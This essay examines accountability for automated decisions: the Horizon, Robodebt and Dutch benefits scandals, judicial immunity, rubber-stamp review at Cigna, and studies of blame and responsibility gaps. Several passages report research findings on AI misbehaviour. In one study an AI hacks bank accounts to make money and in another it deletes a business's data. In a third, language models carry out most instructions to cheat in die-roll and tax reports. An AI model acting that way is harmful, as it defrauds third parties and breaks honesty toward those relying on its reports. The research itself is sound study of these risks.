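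Software can also make false accusations more believable. Jurors in a Horizon trial saw precise figures from a national accounting system and a shopkeeper who couldn't explain them. A clerk's handwritten ledger would not have been quite as convincing, although a dishonest or careless auditor might have been almost as convincing as the software.

Automation is much harder to blame for the lack of consequences. The Dutch case, the only one with a trained model, brought down a government, while no minister resigned over Robodebt, whose calculation was simple enough for a schoolchild to check. Four cases are too few to show that opacity makes no difference, and because all four were exposed, they exclude any scandal in which the model was so opaque that no victim noticed the mistake. But in these four, officials who ignored legal advice, misled an ombudsman and withheld documents did more to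 delay the truth than the software's complexity did.

The cost of going to court also protected the organisations. In 2007 the Post Office won a claim against the subpostmaster Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, for a shortfall of about £26,000. The court ordered Castleton to pay the Post Office's legal costs of around £321,000, and he went bankrupt. Others who doubted Horizon could see how much they might lose by challenging it in court. Class actions and litigation funders reduce that risk, as the Australian settlement shows, but funders take a share of the compensation and need enough victims to make a case worthwhile. They would probably not take a case like Joan's, which involves a single bad refusal from a small agency.

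Delay also helped individuals more than it helped their employers. A government department still exists after ten years and can still pay, but by then its officials have often retired or found other jobs, so the department can no longer discipline them. This would be true after a slow inquiry into any large failure. Automation may lengthen the delay, because victims receive separate letters about separate debts and take time to discover that they have the same complaint.

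### A judge accused of relying on AI

Immunity is the oldest of these protections, and an August 2026 ruling in Nevada shows how it works when the whole complaint is about the use of AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, was representing himself in a family case before a state judge, Mari Parlade. Parlade denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a phrase that the local rules required. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said the phrase was there, but not in capital letters, and took this as proof that AI had read his motions and nobody had checked the result. He sued Parlade in federal court.

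American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act. The Australian tax office had successfully used much the same reasoning to disown its letter to Pintarich.

Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim in *Phillips v. Parlade*. She considered the type of act and its setting, and did not require any particular thought process. "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function", she wrote (quoted in Berman (2026), *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). The dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and Phillips had cited no authority for saying that Parlade had clearly acted without jurisdiction. Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman points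 out that nothing in the decision supports that allegation.

Phillips was a poor claimant for a test case. The US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counts this as at least his tenth federal case arising from complaints about the state courts, none of them successful, and asks why the court should not restrict him from filing more. A more sympathetic claimant would probably have lost too. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court gave immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. The girl was told that doctors were removing her appendix. If immunity covers that, it is hard to see why a judge would lose it by using a chatbot.

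So AI gave Parlade no extra protection. The ruling also shows that attributing a machine's output to a person does not necessarily make that person liable. In the humanities-grants case, Judge McMahon treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own, and the government lost. Navarro in effect treated the disputed ruling as Parlade's own, whatever had produced it, but Parlade could not be sued for that very reason.

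The immunity covers claims for damages, but it has limits. In July 2025 a federal magistrate judge recommended that it should not stop the criminal prosecution of Hannah Dugan, a Milwaukee judge accused of helping a migrant avoid arrest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Advised to Reject Indicted Judge Dugan’s Immunity Defense* (2025). The ruling itself can also still be appealed. If Phillips's motions did contain the required phrase, a higher court in Nevada could have corrected the mistake by reading them, without finding out whether Parlade or a computer had missed it.

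## Does a person who signs off keep the organisation answerable?

The Nevada court treated the disputed ruling as Judge Parlade's own because Parlade had issued it. Many organisations use similar reasoning when an employee approves an AI system's output and they present the result as a human decision. The employee should catch mistakes, notice facts the system did not have, and be able to explain the decision afterwards.

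An employee's sign-off keeps the organisation answerable only if the employee has enough time, information and authority to reach a different decision. Otherwise, the organisation usually stays legally responsible but is no better able to explain what it did. Sign-off can even help the organisation avoid scrutiny, because a decision involving a person may fall outside the rules on automated decisions, and because that person is easy to blame.

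### Blaming the nearest person

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the driver, who had been looking at a phone, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, and often the people who designed and ran it.

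One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks rather than shut down the reactor, and the designers had not given the operators the readings they needed.

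*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This example is less clear than Three Mile Island because the detective could have investigated further, but the department's leaders chose to use a tool that was nearly always wrong.

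Joan's caseworker, who had less freedom than the detective, would be just as easy to blame if Joan's refusal became a scandal.

### Can people tell when a model is wrong?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, policies and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can provide this oversight, and Green argues that most research suggests they can't.

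A person who signs off on a system's output may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces the bias but does not remove it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

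People who do overrule a model often pick the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected a risk tool's advice to release defendants before trial, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which Kentucky judges began following a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. It also cites one in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Explaining the model to its reviewers may not solve this. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a model more even when it was wrong.

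Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, by contrast, found that people in the Netherlands were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In their first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction about teachers' performance, attributed to either an algorithm or an expert, together with other evidence that contradicted it. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. But participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal and found neither this bias nor a greater tendency to follow the algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

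These results count against the idea that people defer to computers in particular. They do not show that the participants checked the advice well, since people can also defer too much to human experts. The second experiment gives reason to doubt that sign-off protects against bias, because a reviewer who accepts a bad score more readily when it fits a stereotype will correct mistakes for some applicants but not others.

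Most of this research concerns predictions and scores. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human direction, give a reviewer far more to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users get so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to them. It cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also argues that people who supervise a system instead of doing the work gradually lose the skill they need to supervise it.

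This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programming. Still, the worry about lost skill seems to apply to benefits offices. After a few years of clicking "approve", Joan's caseworker might no longer know how to assess a rent claim without a score.

### 1.2 seconds for each denial

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna refused to pay, saying in a letter signed by one of its doctors that the test was not "medically necessary". The non-profit news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found that the doctor who signed had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

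Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each illness. Former employees said company doctors rejected claims that did not match in batches, without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said. Internal documents show that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

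Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said nobody went without care, since the reviews happened after treatment. The company would not answer further questions. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, found the explanation unconvincing because Cigna had been paying these claims before. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered, and to save about $2.4 million.

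Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx with his team, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to deny. But a list cannot anticipate every reason a patient may need a test, so a doctor who reads the file may find grounds to approve a claim the list would reject. Many states also require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members have sued in California, alleging that the company broke a rule requiring a thorough and fair review.

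PxDx was a matching rule, so Cigna could not have said it was too complex to explain. The signature implied a doctor's opinion about a particular patient, which the software could not supply.

Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor finally overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Insurers rarely have to defend denials their doctors signed hastily, because few patients appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and PBS reports that customers of American health insurers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

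### Minutes per case and refusals overturned

An auditor can often tell whether careful review was possible before reading any files:

minutes per case = (reviewers × hours each × 60) ÷ cases

Joan's caseworker had ninety letters to clear. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, that allows five minutes for each, with no phone calls or breaks. If it takes 20 minutes to open a file, read the payslips and check them against the rules, the agency needs four caseworkers to clear those ninety letters in a day.

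Cigna would have needed many more doctors to review each denial properly. An article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, reports that the company's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Some of its doctors complained that this was too little time to do a good job. Even at four minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours, or nearly 60 doctors working full-time for two months.

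Reviewers may have enough time and not use it, so regulators also look at how often they disagree with the system. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, warned in 2019 that decisions may legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

No override rate proves by itself that the review was real. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 claims, and 100 of those refusals are wrong.

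| Reviewer | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file | 70 | 18 | 8.8% | 30 |
| Picks 88 claims at random | about 9 | about 79 | 8.8% | about 91 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, although one finds 70 mistakes and the other about nine. A low rate is more informative if the agency also knows how often the model is wrong, because

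share of mistakes caught ≤ override rate ÷ model's error rate.

If staff overturn 1% of the model's refusals, they may have caught every mistake if only 1% of the refusals are wrong, but at most a tenth of the mistakes if 10% are wrong. The Supreme Court therefore had reason to call a high approval rate ambiguous in *Consumers' Research*. To resolve the ambiguity, someone other than the original reviewer has to recheck a random sample of cases, including those the reviewer approved.

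Green objects to treating frequent overrides as a safeguard, arguing that an agency that expects staff to overrule a model often should improve the model or stop using it. But an override rate of zero over many cases is suspicious unless the model is almost never wrong. In the humanities-grants case, nobody could name a grant that an official had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

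Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case, although a regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to do the job. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027.

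Requiring reviewers to stay alert to automation bias may achieve little, since the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system's output. A regulator can more easily verify that reviewers have the 
information and authority to overturn a decision than that they are alert. For example, it can check whether the reviewer's screen shows the applicant's file and has a button for reversing the result.

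Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count.

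Under the ICO's more specific draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result before it affects anyone. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in the decision. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. The guidance was still unfinished on 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

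Joan's caseworker would probably fail this test. But the agency has a reason to argue otherwise, because if the caseworker's click counts as meaningful, the agency does not owe Joan the special safeguards for automated decisions. Green warned that laws of this kind encourage organisations to add a token reviewer.

Regulators have an easier case when no one reviews the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the drivers' complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the reason for the fine as "the complete absence of human intervention". Uber, which has appealed, told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).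 If an employee had clicked "approve" on each deactivation, the regulator would also have had to show that the approvals involved no meaningful review.

### What a reviewer can add

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) tells workshop participants in its instructions that the evidence is against the usual defence of human review, which is that people are better with unusual cases and can take ethics into account. Organisations tend to adopt only systems that are good at their task, so the remaining errors are hard to spot. Green similarly argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask people to check the predictions.

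But a reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve its decisions if the reviewer has information the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. They could also weigh the score against what the caller had reported. Green acknowledges this result as an exception to the general pattern. It is also some of the best evidence that oversight can work, because the staff were making real decisions.

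The same paper cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they expected to answer to others for their decisions. This complicates Elish's warning, since putting a reviewer's name on a decision may make the reviewer more careful as well as easier to blame. It seems fair to name a reviewer who can read the file and change the result. Joan's caseworker had five minutes and no file, so naming the caseworker would mostly add to the pressure.

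Defenders also say people need someone they can speak to. A caseworker can listen to Joan explain that her hours have halved, ask for her latest payslips, and realise the score came from an old record. Joan already has someone to ring, but that person told her the system had decided. To help her, the caseworker would need access to her file and the power to reverse the refusal.

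## Do people blame an organisation less when a machine decided?

If the caseworker cannot help, Joan might take her story to a newspaper. The agency would then have to defend itself to readers, who cannot order it to disclose anything but can pressure a minister. Experiments suggest that blaming the software might help the agency a little. People are usually less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than about the same discrimination by a person, though they are often just as angry with the organisation. When they cannot blame the machine, some blame an employee, a user or even the victim.

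### Anger at a biased algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, gave people made-up stories about a technology company that hired almost no women. In the stories, an outside audit traced this to the first stage of screening, where either an algorithm or a human resources specialist gave women lower ratings. In the main test, 770 Americans rated their outrage at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist.

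Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, which divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

*d* = (73.4 − 61.1) ÷ 29.2 ≈ 0.42

If the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 62% chance that a random reader of the story about the specialist would be angrier than a random reader of the other story. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The effect was smaller in a British sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the population (*d* = 0.26, or about 57%). The first 240 Americans showed no statistically significant difference, and the researchers found one only after recruiting several hundred more. But they also found the difference in five further studies, two about race and one about age.

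The researchers think algorithms provoke less outrage because people see less prejudice behind an algorithm's ratings. In another of their studies, with 783 people, participants were as outraged by an algorithm as by a human when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly. An organisation with a poor record may therefore gain little by blaming its software.

The results for the company itself are mixed.

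| Average rating out of 100 | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the company's hiring practices before learning of any discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at them afterwards | 65 | 60 |
| Blame and anger when judging two discriminating companies side by side | 54 | 60 |
| Praise for a company that hired unusually many women | 42 | 51 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

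People disliked the use of an algorithm even before they learned about the discrimination. Once they learned about it, they were about equally outraged at both companies (65 versus 60, a difference that was not statistically significant). They judged the company with the algorithm slightly more favourably only when they compared the two directly, and they gave it less credit for a good result.

The largest gap in the company's favour is the one in liability, but it comes from 225 men whom the researchers had told that the claim required intentional prejudice. If they thought an algorithm had no such prejudice, a lower rating was a reasonable reading of the law and not necessarily a sign of leniency. The study did not cover claims of disparate impact, which do not require intent. Derek Mobley is pursuing such a claim against Workday.

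Bigman also co-wrote a conference poster that found the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported that, in four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Perhaps publicity about biased algorithms has made people quicker to suspect them. If so, blaming the algorithm will become less useful as an excuse over time.

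### Punishing people who delegate

Saying you are outraged costs nothing, but in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) people could punish each other with real money. At a German university, 149 participants solved picture puzzles and then chose whether to let their own answers or a delegate's determine another person's bonus. For some the delegate was another participant, and for the rest an algorithm that made mistakes about as often as the participants did. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4.

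When the chosen answer was wrong, people who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for those who had relied on their own work. Delegating to a person made almost no difference (€0.83 against €0.73). An algorithm seems to have given some protection, but the evidence is weak. The result for the algorithm was only just statistically significant, and the researchers compared each kind of delegation with doing the work oneself, not with the other kind. Most people also got a small reward even when they failed, so "punishment" here mainly meant a smaller reward.

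The participants did not exploit this leniency. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who doubted their own answers were the most likely to delegate. Companies with lawyers and press offices might notice the advantage of delegating to an algorithm sooner than students would.

Advice may reduce punishment for a selfish decision, whether it comes from a person or a machine. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), people punished selfish decision-makers less if they had received selfish advice than if they had received no advice. People held decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's, but did not punish them more.

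### Blame for public bodies

Studies of governments also conflict. In a survey experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, people blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. But 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. In experiments on three representative American samples, advice from an algorithm affected how people blamed a judge no more than advice from other sources did.

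The Chinese and Dutch experiments differed in both country and kind of harm, so it is hard to say why their results differ. The Dutch respondents may also have remembered the childcare-benefits scandal. They did assign an agency more responsibility if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. This suggests that Joan's agency, even though it chose the vendor, would avoid more blame by saying "the vendor built it" than by saying "the system decided".

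Blaming software may also damage trust in other systems. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and found that people generalise more broadly from a government AI system's failure than from a person's. If a clerk miscalculates Joan's rent, her neighbours may think the clerk is careless, but if a model does it, they may also doubt another agency's model. An agency that blames its software could protect its own managers while making the public more suspicious of a better system elsewhere. It has little reason to avoid this, because much of the harm falls on other agencies.

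### Who takes the machine's share

People readily blame an AI system that chooses a harmful method on its own. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. They did not rate the company that built the AI.

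A court cannot make an AI pay, so jurors who blame one must assign its share of the fault to another party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in made-up cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Each participant divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

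Three of these jurors had given identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they revised them in different ways:

| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror's revision | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror's revision | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror's revision | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company, as the law would if the AI were its employee. The second divided it among the other parties roughly in proportion to their shares. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault, the third juror's revision would cost the victim $15,000. Under the strictest American rule, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

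In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on the AI's whole share of the blame when the AI was taken off the list. A proportional split explains many of these, but in 27% the victim or the user ended up with more than a proportional split would give them. Some of these jurors may have changed their minds, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list to show how often that happens. The researchers also wrote two of the four cases so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, and it may have been sensible not to shift the blame to the company in those cases. Real jurors would also discuss the case with one another and hear from the victim's lawyers.

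Employees can also take on the machine's share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member team that made a harmful mistake with bank loans. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants held a human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did so even when they imagined being that employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The researchers think this happened because the AI seemed less free to act differently. They did not preregister the studies (publish their plans in advance), and they asked about the employee's responsibility rather than the bank's. Still, the results fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

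### From made-up stories to real scandals

In Bigman and colleagues' experiment on outrage at the company, learning about the discrimination raised average outrage from 18 to 62 out of 100. Whether a machine or a person made the decision had a much smaller effect. This fits the scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, where there was a public outcry even though computers were involved.

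The made-up stories also leave out much of what angers people in a real scandal, such as ignored legal warnings and hidden documents. The finding about sexist programmers suggests that anger returns when people can see human prejudice behind a system, and evidence that a manager knew about the errors might have a similar effect. The British outcry over Horizon, for instance, followed a television drama about the subpostmasters.

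In the stories about hiring, an outside audit reported the algorithm's part in the discrimination. A company that says the same thing in its own defence may be less convincing, but those studies did not test this. Every participant was also told that discrimination had occurred. Outside the laboratory, someone has to suspect discrimination first, and people who assume that software is impartial may not. The excuse is therefore probably most useful early on, or in cases too small to attract an investigation, such as Joan's.

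Even so, people who are less angry do not always demand less of the organisation. In a study of 155 technology workers in Norway, Bigman and colleagues found somewhat less outrage at an algorithm than at a person, but no significant difference in how strongly people wanted an apology, an internal audit or more hiring of women. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in these demands.

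### Dishonesty by delegation

Delegating to a machine can also change how the person who delegates behaves. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid 60 cents. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

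- About 75% were honest when they wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2".
- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of examples to train the program.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same. The researchers think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the program, whereas writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" plainly tells it to lie.

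The figures partly reflect the choices people were given. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so even a slight move towards profit counted as cheating. However, the main results held when the researchers measured how much people over-reported. The stakes were also tiny, and an official who risks a job or a prison sentence may be more careful.

How vague the instructions are seems to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and requests for it were not significantly more common when the delegate was a language model than when it was a person. In a similar experiment about tax, people wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human to declare 85%.

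The human and machine delegates differed much more. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

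A manager who wants a benefits office to refuse more claims than the law allows might therefore meet less resistance from a model than from the staff. Staff can also put their objections in writing, as Sandra Palmen did at the Dutch tax authority in a memo that members of parliament could later read. But Köbis and colleagues note that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than instructions to a person. Justin Fox's vague prompt to ChatGPT, for example, came before a judge.

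## Can it happen that nobody is responsible?

A manager who sets a program's dial towards profit and leaves the cheating to it is at fault, however vague the instruction. It is harder to say who is at fault when nobody wanted the harm, everyone took reasonable care, and the system still did something nobody expected. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in such cases, and call this a responsibility gap.

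They are probably right that sometimes nobody deserves blame, but the people who chose and ran the system can still answer for those choices.

Joan's refusal is a poor example of a gap, because her agency used an old payroll record and gave its caseworker no time to check. Suppose instead that the agency is more careful. It has her current payslips, and its model wrongly refuses only 3% of eligible applicants, fewer than its staff used to. The model retrains itself every month on recent cases, and auditors check it twice a year. Then a local warehouse closes, and several of its former workers make fraudulent claims. At its next update, the model begins to treat any sudden fall in working hours as a sign of fraud. It refuses Joan two months later, before the auditors return.

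### The argument from lost control

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning while it works.
3. Such machines sometimes cause harm by doing things that nobody could have predicted.
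4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
5. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Matthias does not state the fourth step. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. Normally a manufacturer transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The manual becomes unreliable when the lift changes its own behaviour. The lift also learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot remove every error without stopping it from learning.

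The second premise applies to fewer systems than it might seem to. Many scoring models stop learning once they are in use, so an agency can test the version it will run, even if nobody can trace how the model produces its scores.

The first premise is more doubtful, because it depends on how much a person must know. Matthias says in a footnote that statistics about how well lifts perform do not help to settle who is responsible, because they are no guarantee against errors. But people can be responsible for risks they know only as statistics. If 4,000 eligible people apply to Joan's agency each year, its managers can expect the model to wrongly refuse about 120 of them. The managers can be responsible for those refusals without knowing that Joan will be among them, just as a driver who speeds past a school can be responsible for hitting a child without knowing beforehand which child might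 step out.

*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not control what it went on to learn, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow thinks respect for an enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society will not give up learning machines and must find new ways to deal with the gap.

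Sparrow's aircraft acts for its own reasons, whereas a scoring model is optimised for a target that its developers set. He also gives an example closer to a benefits office, in which a fighter pilot decides whether to shoot after software has marked each object on the screen as friend or foe. Like Joan's caseworker, the pilot makes the final decision but relies on the software's assessment.

### Many hands

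The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government 24 years before Matthias's paper. AI adds more hands, such as vendors and data suppliers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous AI agents, responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people give up the search for responsible individuals too soon. One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuses one official, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible for what was done. Another excuse is ignorance. Thompson replies that executives need not have foreseen a particular mistake to be responsible for it, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

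Describing the outcome more narrowly also helps identify who is responsible. The Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage as a whole, but investigators can ask who neglected the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, perhaps nobody caused Joan's refusal, but someone decided to check the model only twice a year even though it changes every month.

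Thompson accepts that blaming each person for their own part has a limit, because the harm may still seem far out of proportion to those parts.

### Four gaps instead of one

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "responsibility" for several obligations. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four, and there can be a gap in one but not in another.

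| Form of responsibility | What it involves | In Joan's case, if the agency was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong one intended, knew about or could control | Perhaps nobody is culpable |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | The caseworker cannot tell Joan why the model refused her |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their conduct to a public forum | The agency can explain its choice of model, its tests and its audits, but perhaps not the vendor's design |
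| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Someone should have asked how the model would react to a sudden loss of jobs |

Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. Even if it succeeds, the agency can still keep records, answer questions and pay Joan what it owes her. Conversely, if an official deliberately refuses claims and destroys the files, the official is to blame, but there may be no explanation of why the claims were refused.

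The other gaps can arise even in systems that do not learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare. A new contract might have closed that gap, because the contractors' secrecy was part of the problem.

A culpability gap can also weaken active responsibility, because designers and managers who can usually avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm. This is a good reason to care about blame even when the victim has been compensated.

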